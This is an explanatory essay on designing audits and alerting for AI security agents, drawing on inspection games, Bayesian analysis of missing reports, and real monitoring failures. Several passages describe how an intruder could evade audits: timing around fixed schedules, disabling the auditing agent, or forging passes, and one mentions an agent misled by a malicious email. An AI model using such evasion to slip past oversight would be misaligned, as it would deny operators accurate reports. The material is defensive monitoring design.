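Inspection games, a branch of game theory, start from the difference between a random fault and an intruder. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces them back to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s. In these models, an inspector with limited resources tries to catch somebody who chooses when to break the rules. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes this from quality control, where there is no adversary. A security agent has to deal with both random faults and intruders. Fixed audit times are best for finding a fault such as an expired certificate, because its timing doesn't depend on the audits, but an intruder may well plan around a fixed schedule.

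Avenhaus and Krieger describe the best timing for an inspector who has one surprise inspection to use before a guaranteed one. Suppose a platform always has audits at midnight and noon, with one more in between. If the extra audit always runs at 6 a.m., an intruder can count on six hours undetected. If its time is random and the intruder can't see it, the inspector can reduce the average undetected time to 12/e hours, or about 4.4 (e is roughly 2.718). The inspector does this by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and running the audit 12(1 − e^(−u)) hours after midnight.

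Under this rule, the surprise audit never happens later than about 7:35 a.m., because an intruder who starts after that has little time left before the noon audit. Until then, the intruder gains nothing by waiting. Each minute of delay makes it more likely that the surprise audit has already passed, but also leaves one less minute before noon, and under this rule the two effects cancel out.

The same approach works with more inspections. For three surprise audits and one guaranteed audit a day, a solution that Avenhaus and Krieger credit to Diamond gives an average delay before detection of 15% of the period, or 3.6 hours. It uses a fairly complicated formula to set all three surprise audit times from a single random draw. The simpler rule of one audit at a random moment in each window also takes four audits a day, and its average delay is 3.75 hours, about nine minutes longer.

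The models can account for surprise inspections that miss things. In the 12-hour example, the average rises from 4.4 to 5.4 hours if the surprise audit catches 80% of intrusions. But the models assume that the guaranteed inspection at the end catches everything, which isn't true of an AI auditor that misses the same kinds of intrusion whenever it runs.

Avenhaus and Krieger find that evenly spaced fixed times are optimal when the intruder can observe the inspections, so random timing is useful only if the audits are hard to observe. An intruder who is already on the platform might read the timer's settings or notice the agent logging in, so the operator should keep the timer on another system. Cai leaves the exact times of the nightly jobs out of the published account for security reasons. GitHub publishes the Architecture Guardian's source and its usual starting time.

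An operator can announce that it runs random audits while keeping their times secret. Avenhaus and colleagues call it leadership when an inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In the model in *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016), the inspector commits to a randomised schedule, and the inspected party then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. This depends on the inspected party weighing the risk of getting caught. An employee with a job to lose probably does, but an anonymous attacker or an agent following instructions from a malicious email may not.

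Monitors can also run between audits. *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (2026) models the window between two scheduled audits of a power grid's clocks as a contest between an attacker and a defender whose tools include monitors.

### Surprise inspections in practice

Predictable timing does seem to change people's behaviour, though the effect may be modest. Inspectors of US nursing homes typically arrive unannounced but on a schedule that the homes can guess. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that the homes made less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. It estimates that unpredictable timing would produce as much extra effort as 10% more inspections. That is a real saving for nursing homes, but if a software audit takes six minutes,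 running 10% more audits may be easier than making their timing unpredictable.

*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that nearly all of the improvements nursing homes made in response to an inspection disappeared as soon as it was over. The inspection ratings still helped predict which homes were better, but they probably didn't reflect how good the homes were on an ordinary day. A pass from the security agent has the same limitation if anyone on the platform knows when to prepare for the audit.

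Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on making inspections hard to predict, but states and plants limit how surprising an inspection can be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states don't divert material to weapons, and to deter them from doing so "by the risk of early detection". Yet its standard safeguards agreement normally requires at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at some sites and a week's notice at the rest. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has also required plants to phone it promptly when an inspector arrives without notice, and to keep the inspector out until it has confirmed his or her credentials.

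A software audit doesn't have these problems. Avenhaus and Krieger mention 2:17 a.m. on a Sunday as a time when a nuclear inspector might not get in, but the security agent can run then as easily as at noon. The operator only has to start a timer at the beginning of each window and add a random delay of up to six hours.

The IAEA's method for deciding how often to inspect is perhaps more useful to the operator than its experience with surprise inspections. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon components, from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. It uses these estimates to set target detection times, and uses those to decide how often to inspect, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a report from NPEC, a US non-proliferation think tank.

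The operator of the hosting platform can estimate how long an intruder would need to copy the customer database. If it would take an hour and the intrusion begins at a random moment, an audit every six hours has only a 13% chance (0.8 × 1/6) of catching it before the copy is complete. Changing the time of the audits won't improve that chance much. The operator needs a control that blocks large exports, or a monitor that watches them as they happen.

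## What silence tells the reader

Anyone who sets up regular checks has to decide which results to hear about. *How to Detect Cron Failures in AI Agent Systems* describes 43 scheduled agent jobs that a developer called anicca ran on a Mac Mini under the agent software OpenClaw, at intervals from five minutes to a day. When a job succeeded, it posted a message to Slack. When a job failed, the error went only into a file on the computer.

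A daily job called roundtable-standup last succeeded at 9 a.m. on 4 March. At 8 p.m. on 7 March, while checking something else, the developer discovered that it had stopped. By then, three messages in a row had failed to arrive.

The job was still on the list of scheduled jobs, and other jobs were still running, so nothing looked broken. A job that posts a success every five minutes adds 288 messages a day to a channel, which makes one missing message easy to overlook. anicca calls it a failure but found no record of the job running on those days, so it may have crashed or never started. The developer partly blames OpenClaw for not retrying failed jobs, although OpenClaw's documentation page *Scheduled tasks* now describes retries and failure notices.

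Silence from a monitor that reports only good news is informative, at least to a reader who knows that a report was due.

### Three reporting rules

A reporting rule determines which verdicts a monitor sends to the operator. The monitor can report only passes (pass-only reporting), only failures (failure-only reporting), or every verdict.

Suppose the security agent audits the hosting platform every six hours, with the following figures:

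- There is a 5% chance that the platform has a fault at the time of an audit.
- The detection rate, d, is 0.8.
- The false-alarm rate, q, is 0.02. This is the share of faultless cases that the agent flags.
- The delivery rate, a, is 0.95. This is the probability that a scheduled check runs and any message it should send arrives.

These figures are illustrative, and measured detection rates vary a lot. We also assume that every completed check ends in a pass or a fail, and that outages (missed checks and lost messages) are equally likely whether or not there is a fault.

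Under pass-only reporting, when there is a fault, the operator receives a pass only if the agent misses the fault and the message arrives. This has probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the probability of silence is 0.81. When there is no fault, the operator receives a pass with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 and hears nothing with probability 0.069. Silence is therefore almost twelve times as likely with a fault as without one.

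Faults are rare, however, so the operator also has to take the initial 5% into account. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

P(fault | silence) = (0.05 × 0.81) / (0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.069) = 0.0405 / 0.10605 ≈ 38%

The same calculation for a pass gives:

P(fault | pass) = (0.05 × 0.19) / (0.05 × 0.19 + 0.95 × 0.931) = 0.0095 / 0.89395 ≈ 1.1%

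Under failure-only reporting, the operator receives an alarm with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 if there is a fault and 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 if there isn't. The probabilities of silence are 0.24 and 0.981. This gives:

P(fault | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.76) / (0.05 × 0.76 + 0.95 × 0.019) = 0.038 / 0.05605 ≈ 68%

P(fault | silence) = (0.05 × 0.24) / (0.05 × 0.24 + 0.95 × 0.981) = 0.012 / 0.94395 ≈ 1.3%

If the agent reports every verdict, the operator hears nothing only when the agent or its channel is down. Such an outage has a probability of 0.05 whether or not there is a fault, so silence leaves the chance of a fault at 5%.

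| Reporting rule | Chance of a fault after a pass | After an alarm | After silence | Share of audits that produce a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-only | 1.1% | No alarms sent | 38% | 89% |
| Failure-only | No passes sent | 68% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Every verdict | 1.1% | 68% | 5% | 95% |

The agent does the same work under all three rules. With failure-only reporting, the operator gets a message about every four and a half days, compared with nearly four a day under the other two. A busy operator would understandably prefer failure-only reporting.

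### Ambiguous, but still evidence

When an agent reports only passes, its silence raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 38%. That is fairly strong evidence of a fault, but the silence can have other causes. Over 20,000 audits, the operator could expect 2,121 silences: about 1,000 from outages, 760 from faults that the agent flagged, and 361 from false alarms. Fifty of the outages would coincide with a fault, so 810 of the silences, or 38%, would involve one.

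The operator can't tell from silence alone which of these cases occurred. The operator also can't tell what the fault is, as they could from an alarm that identified it, because an open database and an expired certificate produce the same missing message. Still, a missing pass is usually worth investigating, because 83% of the silences result from either a flagged fault or an outage, and the operator would want to know about both.

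When would silence really be uninformative? Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a precise definition of neutral news: it leaves every possible starting belief unchanged. This happens only when the news is equally likely whatever the truth is. For the pass-only agent, the probability of silence with a fault minus the probability of silence without one is:

[1 − a(1 − d)] − [1 − a(1 − q)] = a(d − q)

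Silence is therefore neutral only if a is zero, so that no message ever arrives, or if d equals q, so that the agent flags faulty and faultless platforms equally often. In the second case, the agent is useless under any reporting rule, because its passes and alarms are uninformative too.

Silence can still be close to neutral if delivery is poor:

| Delivery rate (a) | Chance of a fault after pass-only silence | After failure-only silence |
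|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |

If every report is delivered, a missing pass is as informative as an alarm, except that it doesn't identify the fault. At a delivery rate of 0.3, the operator hears nothing after most audits, so a silence raises the chance of a fault only from 5% to 6.5%. A small improvement in an already high delivery rate makes a large difference. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the chance of a fault after a silence from 38% to 59%, because it removes most of the innocent explanations for the silence. A pass that arrives is equally good evidence at any delivery rate above zero.

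Not knowing the schedule has the same effect as poor delivery. Suppose the operator knows that the agent runs every six hours but not when, and no message has arrived in the last hour. The chance that a report was due in that hour was only one in six, so the effective delivery rate is about 0.16 and the chance of a fault rises only to 5.7%. An operator who knew that the report was due at noon would have put it at 38%.

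An operator who doesn't notice the gap is worse off than either of them. The last message was a pass, so the operator still believes that things are fine, on evidence that gets older every day. This is roughly what happened to anicca, whose channel was still receiving other good news.

### A longer silence

Several missing passes in a row make a fault steadily more likely only if the outages are independent. In that case, two silences would raise the chance of a lasting fault to 88%. But a crashed agent usually stays crashed, so its second silence adds no information about the platform.

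Suppose that an outage lasts until somebody repairs it, that any fault was already present at the first audit, and that each completed audit has an independent 80% chance of catching it. The chance of a fault is 38% after one silence and 41% after two, but it falls to 11% after twelve, or three days of audits, because a working agent would probably have missed the fault at least once by then and sent a pass by mistake. After twelve silences in a row, the agent is about 94% likely to be down.

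The answer changes if the agent always recognises the same 80% of faults and always misses the rest. It would then always flag a fault it recognises, so it could easily stay silent for three days while working perfectly. The chance of a fault would be about 46%. An operator rarely knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so it's hard to estimate the chance of a fault after a long silence.

The 11% isn't reassuring anyway. If the agent has been down for three days, nobody has been auditing the platform, and new faults may have appeared since the first missed report.

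### When silence looks like health

Failure-only reporting has the opposite problem, because a dead agent is as quiet as one that finds nothing wrong.

Milgrom gives a period without failure as an example of good news about a system whose failure rate is unknown, but it is good news only if a failure would have been visible. In the failure-only example, one silence lowers the chance of a fault to 1.3% because the monitoring agent is probably working. If that agent has crashed, the silence isn't evidence either way and the chance of a fault is still 5%.

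The chance of an undetected fault rises the longer nobody checks, even though the operator hears nothing the whole time. If each day brings a 5% chance of a new fault that lasts until somebody finds it, the platform will have about a 51% chance of at least one fault after two weeks without checks.

The silence is also weak evidence that the agent is down. One silence raises the chance of an outage from 5% to 5.3%, compared with 47% under pass-only reporting. If the agent either works throughout or has been down from the start, the chance that it is down is still only about 15% after two weeks of silence. That chance rises mostly because a working agent would probably have raised a false alarm by then, so an outage would be harder to notice in a better agent with fewer false alarms.

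"Unable to assess" verdicts cause a similar problem. If an auditing agent's permission to read the account list expires, it can't pass or fail that part of the audit. An agent that reports only failures then sends nothing, and the operator takes the silence as good news. An agent that reports only passes also sends nothing, but the operator has reason to worry.

anicca's solution to the missing standup messages has some of these weaknesses. A new script runs every six hours and looks up the last time each job appeared in a log. If that was more than 24 hours ago, it posts a warning to Slack. According to the developer, this would have cut the time to detect the standup problem from 72 hours to under six. That's a big improvement, but the script posts nothing when all is well, and it runs on the same scheduler as the jobs it checks. If the scheduler stops, the script stops too. The whole channel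 might then go quiet, which is easier to notice than one missing message, but no warning would come.

The script also doesn't check whether a job succeeded. The new log includes failed runs, and the script reads only the time of the latest entry, so a job that crashes every morning looks healthy. A job that has never run produces a warning in the script's output but no message on Slack. Fixing these problems requires a record of every run and an alarm that doesn't depend on the same machine.

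### When faults cause the silence

In practice, an auditing agent's outages may be related to the faults it is supposed to report. A full disk might stop both the customer database and the agent that audits it, or an intruder might disable the agent before doing anything else.

When the agent reports every verdict, silence is more informative if a fault also makes reports less likely to arrive. Suppose 95% of reports arrive when there is no fault, but only 70% when there is one. If the chance of a fault was 5% before the silence, it is 24% after it, although the silence still doesn't show what the fault is.

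In an extreme case, every fault is an intrusion and every intruder shuts the agent down before it can report. The chance of an intrusion after silence is then 51% if the agent reports every verdict and 43% if it reports only passes. If it reports only failures, silence leaves the chance at about 5%, and every alarm that arrives is false. An operator who relied on the earlier calculation would put this chance at 1.3%.

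The best argument for having the monitoring agent report passes as well as failures, despite the extra messages, is that it makes the operator harder to fool. If the agent reports only failures, an intruder just has to stop it, because the operator will take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong. If the operator expects a pass every six hours, the intruder has to forge one or leave the agent running and deceive it. This only works if the operator notices when a pass is missing.

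### Why economists read silence as bad news

Economists have studied the similar question of what a buyer should conclude when a seller keeps quiet about a product. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are in it. He can disclose as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie.

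If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. If it held three apples, the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller can't gain from being vague, so he might as well reveal the exact number.

This process is called unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 disclose their grades, the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then has a reason to disclose too, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, and so on down to the lowest grade.

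Milgrom finds the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An operator could treat an incomplete report similarly. If the security agent usually runs twelve checks and its message lists nine passes, the operator shouldn't assume that the other three passed.

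These arguments depend on what the buyer knows. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom's buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and he leaves open what happens when they can't. The operator of a pass-only agent has neither kind of knowledge, because the agent may be down and have no result to report.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) comes closer to the operator's position. Dye asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One possible reason, which Smith works through with a later version of the model by Jung and Kwon, is that some managers don't have the information and can't prove that they don't. Investors can't tell them from managers who are withholding bad news, so withholding it lowers the share price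 less than disclosing it would.

Smith sets an exercise in which a firm can have one of three values. Suppose these are 80, 100 and 120, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the manager has a 95% chance of knowing which is correct. A manager who knows that the firm is worth 100 or 120 will disclose it, while one who knows that it's worth 80 will keep quiet. Investors should therefore value a silent firm at:

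(0.95 × 0.25 × 80 + 0.05 × 100) / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 83

That's close to the worst case. If managers know the value only 30% of the time, the answer is about 98, and silence is only slightly bad news. The chance that a manager knows the value corresponds to the security agent's delivery rate.

Smith suggests that the model may suit drug companies, because investors don't know when the results of a trial will arrive. He finds it less convincing for earnings forecasts, since it's hard to believe that a firm knows nothing useful about its own earnings. An operator who has lost track of the audit schedule is in the same position as the drug company's investors.

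Investors have to think about a manager's motives when interpreting silence, because the manager chooses when to keep quiet. If an auditing agent follows a fixed reporting rule, its operator only needs to know the rule and the rates at which things go wrong. Motives matter again if the agent, or somebody who can block its messages, has some discretion. In the model, the more often managers are uninformed, the more bad news the informed ones can hide. Frequent outages would similarly make it easier to hide a failed audit.

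### Whether people actually draw the inference

Even when silence is clearly bad news, people tend to underestimate how bad. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

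In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should take silence to mean 1. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 reported it, but only 44.5% of those with a 2 did. The senders who withheld a 2 were right to do so, because receivers guessed too high when they saw no report. Without feedback, the average guess after silence was between 2.2 and 2.3.

When players learned the true number after every round, the average guess fell to 1.9 and behaviour eventually approached the theoretical prediction. Taking turns as sender and receiver wasn't enough to produce this change, and neither was a summary, near the end, of how often senders had reported each number.

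Most of the participants were undergraduates playing for small sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people who run hosting platforms. But the receivers had an easier task in one respect, because they saw a blank space where the message would have been and knew that the sender had chosen not to fill it. The operator sees no such blank space at noon. The operator also gets little feedback without investigating each missing pass and recording the cause, which would also give a better estimate of the delivery rate.

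### Late or dead

The calculations assume the operator can tell whether a report is missing. But the noon report might arrive at 12:10, so at 12:05 the operator has to decide whether it is missing or just late.

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes a formal version of this problem, in networks of processes with no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation can take. In such a network, no process can be certain whether another has crashed or is only "very slow", even if no messages are lost. The paper's model assumes that none are, but the operator has to allow for lost messages too.

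Earlier researchers had shown that, because of this uncertainty, if even one process might crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the others will agree on a common decision. Chandra and Toueg's solution gives each process a failure detector, which keeps a list of processes it suspects of having crashed. The detector may be wrong, and it can remove a process from the list later.

Researchers judge failure detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that are still running. A detector can be complete by suspecting every process, or accurate by suspecting none, but it is hard to achieve enough of both.

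One way to build a failure detector is to have every process send regular messages, called heartbeats. OpenClaw uses the same word for a timed wake-up of the agent. If no message arrives within a time limit, the detector adds the process to its list of suspected processes. If a message arrives later, the detector removes the process from the list and allows it more time in future. In many real systems, the time limit eventually becomes long enough to prevent most false suspicions, but this isn't guaranteed. *Failure detectors*, a set of Harvard course notes, describes failure detectors in most systems as an abstraction of time.

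The operator of the pass-only agent can account for late reports by basing the delivery rate only on reports that normally arrive by a given time. If half of the reports that will ever arrive normally do so by 12:05, the effective delivery rate at that point is 0.475, and silence means only an 8% chance of a fault. If nearly all of them normally arrive by 12:30, silence at that point means a chance close to 38%. A short time limit therefore leads to many pointless investigations, while a long one gives an intruder more time.

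Chandra and Toueg's failure detectors are designed for processes that stop, not for ones that keep running but do their job badly. A heartbeat can therefore help explain a missing pass, but it can't replace one.

In the paper's recommended algorithms, a detector that keeps suspecting working processes can stop them from reaching a decision, but it can't make them reach contradictory ones. An older system called Isis forced wrongly suspected processes to crash, which made the suspicion true. An operator who kills and restarts the security agent whenever its report is late does something similar, and may interrupt an audit that was about to find a fault. It would be safer to pause risky changes to the platform and check whether the agent is still running. If the report then arrives, the operator has lost only a little time.

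## Making a missing report noticeable

An operator who relies on a noon report has to notice when it doesn't come. A deadline alarm, also called a dead man's switch, can do this more reliably by alerting somebody if an expected message hasn't arrived by a set time. In several well-documented failures, there was no such alarm, and people assumed that nothing was wrong when a broken monitor went silent.

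### Silences that people misread

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. No new alarms arrived after 2:14 p.m., according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of NERC, North America's grid reliability council. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* explains that three high-voltage lines went out of service after touching trees, but the operators didn't know and did nothing. They worked out what was happening when the control-room lights flickered at 3:41 p.m. By then it was too late to stabilise the grid, according to ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid*, and 50 million people lost power.

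The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* attributes the blackout partly to FirstEnergy having no procedures to keep its operators aware of whether their critical monitoring tools were working. If the system had sent a harmless test alarm every five minutes, and a timer had flagged any that didn't arrive, operators would probably have discovered the alarm failure by 2:30.

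GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had warnings for failed backups, but they never arrived. On 31 January 2017, an engineer trying to repair a standby database accidentally deleted data from the main one. When staff looked for the daily backups, they found an empty storage folder. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the backup program was the wrong version for the database, so it stopped with an error. The system sent an email about each error, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the authentication it required.

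GitLab recovered most of its data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make for a test about six hours earlier. Without that copy, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. It still lost about six hours' worth, which affected roughly 5,000 projects. Nobody had been responsible for testing the backups.

Warnings can also go to the wrong person. A developer at Pleroma, a social-networking software project, needed a backup and found that the latest one dated from February 2022. Any emails about the problem would have gone to an engineer who no longer worked there.

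Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, inspected its network traffic for attacks with a device that needed a valid digital certificate to read encrypted traffic. When the certificate expired, the device stayed on but let encrypted traffic through uninspected. The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) describes a 76-day attack that began on 13 May 2017. The attackers sent 9,000 queries to 48 databases and found unencrypted personal data 265 times.

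The committee says the device had been inactive for 19 months. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, says the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, in a passage quoted by SecureWorld. On either account, the device inspected nothing during the attack. An administrator found the expired certificate during a routine equipment check, and signs of the intrusion appeared once inspection resumed.

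Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, according to the committee's announcement, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by Tech Monitor, calculated that 67 of the company's web applications couldn't have produced any intrusion alerts for almost two years. He argued that a company needs a process for noticing when it gets no such alerts.

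Imoto's *I Cron-Scheduled 7 AI Agents. 2 Silently Failed for 18 Days* describes seven scheduled agents, two of which stopped working after Imoto renamed a file they depended on. Their scripts crashed before reaching the lines that send failure alerts. For 18 days, a dashboard showed five agent runs a day instead of seven, but the steady count looked healthy.

Renze's *AI Agent Silent Failures* describes a health check that found a chat service wasn't running and wrote a warning to a log every two minutes for six hours. It logged 180 warnings, but no alert reached a human. Renze tells the story in the agent's voice, and both accounts are blog posts that nobody seems to have checked independently, but neither author had much reason to invent such an embarrassing mistake.

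### What the design needs

Every audit, and each check within it, should end in a stored verdict of pass, fail or unable to assess. An "unable to assess" verdict needs to alert the operator to a problem with the monitor. If Equifax's device had reported each day that it couldn't read encrypted traffic, the company would have had months to renew the expired certificate before the attack.

Distinguishing a deliberate skip from a failure is also useful. Imoto now gives each agent a set of exit codes, numbers that a program returns when it stops. Different codes show whether the agent finished its task, had a broken setup, ran but produced nothing usable, or chose to skip the day's work. Without a separate code for skipping, the alerts would go off on legitimately quiet days and Imoto would learn to ignore them.

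The system should keep a run record, with a numbered entry for every scheduled audit. The numbers have to come from the schedule, because if the agent creates each entry when it starts work, an audit that never starts leaves no entry and the record looks complete. Each entry should show when the audit was due, when it started and finished, what it covered, its verdicts and whether any message got through. The agent should be able to add to the record but not edit it.

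The agent also shouldn't be solely responsible for reporting its own failures. Imoto runs each agent through an ordinary wrapper script, which records the agent's exit code, logs the run and contacts an outside timing service. If the agent crashes in its first second, the wrapper still reports the crash. If the wrapper never starts, the outside service alerts Imoto after 24 hours without a message.

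This deadline alarm should run on separate infrastructure from the auditor. With the delivery rate of 0.95 used earlier, 5% of audits produce no report. If the alarm is down 2% of the time, independently of the auditor, both fail together in 0.1% of audits, or about one and a half times a year at four audits a day. If the alarm instead runs on the auditor's machine, and that machine's failures cause 40% of the missing reports, the operator would not be alerted to about 30 missing reports a year, because the alarm would be down too.

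The alarm also needs its own channel. If audit reports arrive by email, the alarm could go out by text message, so that a mail fault like GitLab's can't block both.

The alarm should sound when no completed verdict arrives, even if heartbeats do. Renze's health check could have sent every heartbeat on time throughout the six hours. A missing heartbeat can still reveal a dead machine sooner.

### One missed audit

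Suppose the security agent's audit number 201 passes at midnight. At 3 a.m., the disk on the agent's own server fills up and the server stops.

The operator keeps the run record with a different hosting company. At 6 a.m., the record opens entry 202 and marks it as due, but the audit doesn't start on the agent's server. An audit normally takes about six minutes, so the operator has set the deadline at 6:30. When the deadline passes, the alarm changes the entry to "not run" and texts the operator that audit 202 never started, along with the time and verdict of the last completed audit.

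The operator now knows that nobody has checked the platform since midnight. The missing start message also suggests the problem is with the server or the timer. If the start message had arrived but the audit had not finished, a crash partway through would have been more likely.

The operator clears the disk and repeats the audit at 7:15. The new audit covers everything since midnight and gets its own entry beside the original, which still reads "not run". Eleven of the twelve checks pass. The twelfth returns "unable to assess" because the agent's access to the backup settings has expired, and the operator gets a message about that too.

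A heartbeat from the server every five minutes, with a short time limit, could have revealed the outage by about 3:10. But it wouldn't have revealed the expired access, because the server was working normally when that check failed.

### The case for quiet monitors

One objection to reporting every verdict is that people stop reading the reports, a problem called alert fatigue. The personal assistant's half-hourly check would produce 48 messages a day, and the security agent would add four. Brent Ozar, a database consultant, writes in *SQL Server DBA’s Guide to the Gitlab Outage* (2017) that he knows far too many administrators who send all their monitoring emails to a folder and glance at it now and then. These administrators might miss a real alarm.

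The objection is a good one, but it applies only to interrupting people. The system can store every verdict and interrupt the operator only for a fault, a check that couldn't run or a missed deadline. With the earlier illustrative figures, and leaving aside checks that can't run, the operator would get about three messages a week, compared with nearly four a day if the system sent one for every verdict. Reporting only failures would mean even fewer messages, but it would hide outages.

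Silence is then much easier to interpret, because once the deadline has passed without a message, the record has almost certainly received a pass. After a single audit, this silence is only slightly better evidence than silence under failure-only reporting. The main advantage is that an auditor that has stopped working can't go unnoticed for weeks unless the alarm has failed too.

Nearly half of the operator's messages would be about missing reports. That may be annoying, but the remedy is to make delivery more reliable. At a delivery rate of 0.99, the operator would get a message only about once every three and a half days.

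A daily summary is easy to add. "Four audits due, four completed, all passed" takes a few seconds to read, and "four due, three completed" shows that one is missing even if the alarm didn't go off. GitLab added a public dashboard for its backups after the outage. Its postmortem used the dashboard to point out that the latest backup was already three days old, because the company had suspended backups while it rebuilt its standby databases.

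### What current products do

OpenClaw's heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to check whether anything needs attention. An agent that finds nothing replies NO_REPLY, and the software drops the reply before it reaches the user, according to OpenClaw's current documentation (*Heartbeat*). Users can switch on all-clear messages for agents that still use the older reply, HEARTBEAT_OK.

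If the older reply, HEARTBEAT_OK, appears at the start or end of a message and the rest is 300 characters or shorter, OpenClaw drops the whole message. If an operations agent wrote "HEARTBEAT_OK, but one invoice went to an account I couldn't verify", OpenClaw would drop the warning too.

OpenClaw also skips a check when the agent is busy, its checklist is empty, the time falls outside the user's chosen hours, or the software doesn't know where to send alerts. If the user has turned off scheduled automations, no timed heartbeats run, there is no fallback timer, and the only notice is a warning logged at startup. On the user's phone, all of these cases look the same as a check that found nothing wrong.

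Panaversity's *Make It Proactive*, a course on an older version of OpenClaw, calls silent heartbeats "proof that the agent is alive, watching, and has nothing to report". A log entry might be evidence of that, but the lack of a message on the phone isn't, because a dropped WhatsApp connection can also cause it. The same lesson lists this as the most common reason a test message doesn't arrive.

The user can look up the last heartbeat event, and the stored conversation may still contain the hidden replies. For recurring checks, OpenClaw recommends separate scheduled jobs, each with its own run history. An operations agent should use one of these jobs.

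Lens, a tool for managing clusters of servers, has a more careful filter. *Heartbeat Monitoring* explains that Lens' agents check systems every eight hours by default. Lens doesn't deliver an empty report or an exact repeat of the last delivered report within 24 hours. A small AI model then compares any remaining report with the last alert and decides whether to deliver it. If the call to the model fails, Lens delivers the report anyway, which risks a duplicate but avoids losing an alert. An alert can still be lost if the model answers but mistakes a new fault for an old one.

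Lens records every run, including those whose reports it suppressed, so the operator can look for such mistakes afterwards. After five consecutive failures, Lens stops the heartbeat and notifies the user. At the default interval, the notice comes 40 hours after the last successful check. If the organisation exceeds its spending limit, Lens skips the check and doesn't count it as a failure, so the five-failure notice may never come.

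Google Cloud's preview service for detecting attacks on AI agents monitors them continuously instead of on a schedule. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* states that the service stores no information when it finds no incident, so the operator can't later confirm that it analysed a particular session. The service's watcher process can take up to a minute to start, so a very short session might go unmonitored. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Platform Threat Detection* shows how to check whether the service is enabled, but this doesn't establish that it worked on a given day.

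Supabase, a database hosting company, comes closest to the design described above. Its *Automate with agents* provides a prompt for an agent that reviews a project's security once a day. The agent must record each check as a finding, as clear or as unable to assess. It doesn't notify the user about clear runs, but it keeps every outcome in the run record, and Supabase instructs it to "never treat a failed or incomplete check as clear". If it can't fetch its instructions, it must report that it can't assess the project rather than guess.

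This setup has two weaknesses. First, the agent reports that it can't assess something only when the problem is new or has changed, so an operator who misses the first message about expired access may not get another. A weekly reminder until somebody fixes the problem would be safer. Second, the rules are instructions to a model, which may not follow them every time. A script could check that each run has a verdict for every item on the list.

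| Product | When nothing is wrong | What it keeps | When a check can't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw heartbeat | No message by default | The last event, and possibly hidden replies | Skips some checks without a message |
| Lens | No message | Every run | Notice after five failures in a row, but not for budget skips |
| Google Cloud | No finding | Nothing | No separate verdict described |
| Supabase | No message | Every outcome | Notice when the problem is new or has changed |

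None of the four sets of documentation describes an alarm, run on separate infrastructure, that goes off when a check hasn't started by its deadline. Operators can add one by using a wrapper like Imoto's or by having a script contact an outside timer whenever a complete set of verdicts reaches the run record.

### Switching the auditor off

An alarm that almost never goes off may be broken, so the operator should test it with a drill. After the six-hour failure, Renze stopped the chat service to test the new alert. The alert failed because the notification code had a bug that appeared only when it had to send a real alert.

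To test whether anyone would notice a missing auditor, the security agent's operator could disable the timer shortly before an audit. The alarm should reach the right phone soon after the deadline and name the missing audit. The run record should show "not run", and the next audit should cover the period that was missed. Testing whether a working auditor recognises a fault requires a planted test, in which the operator inserts a known fault.

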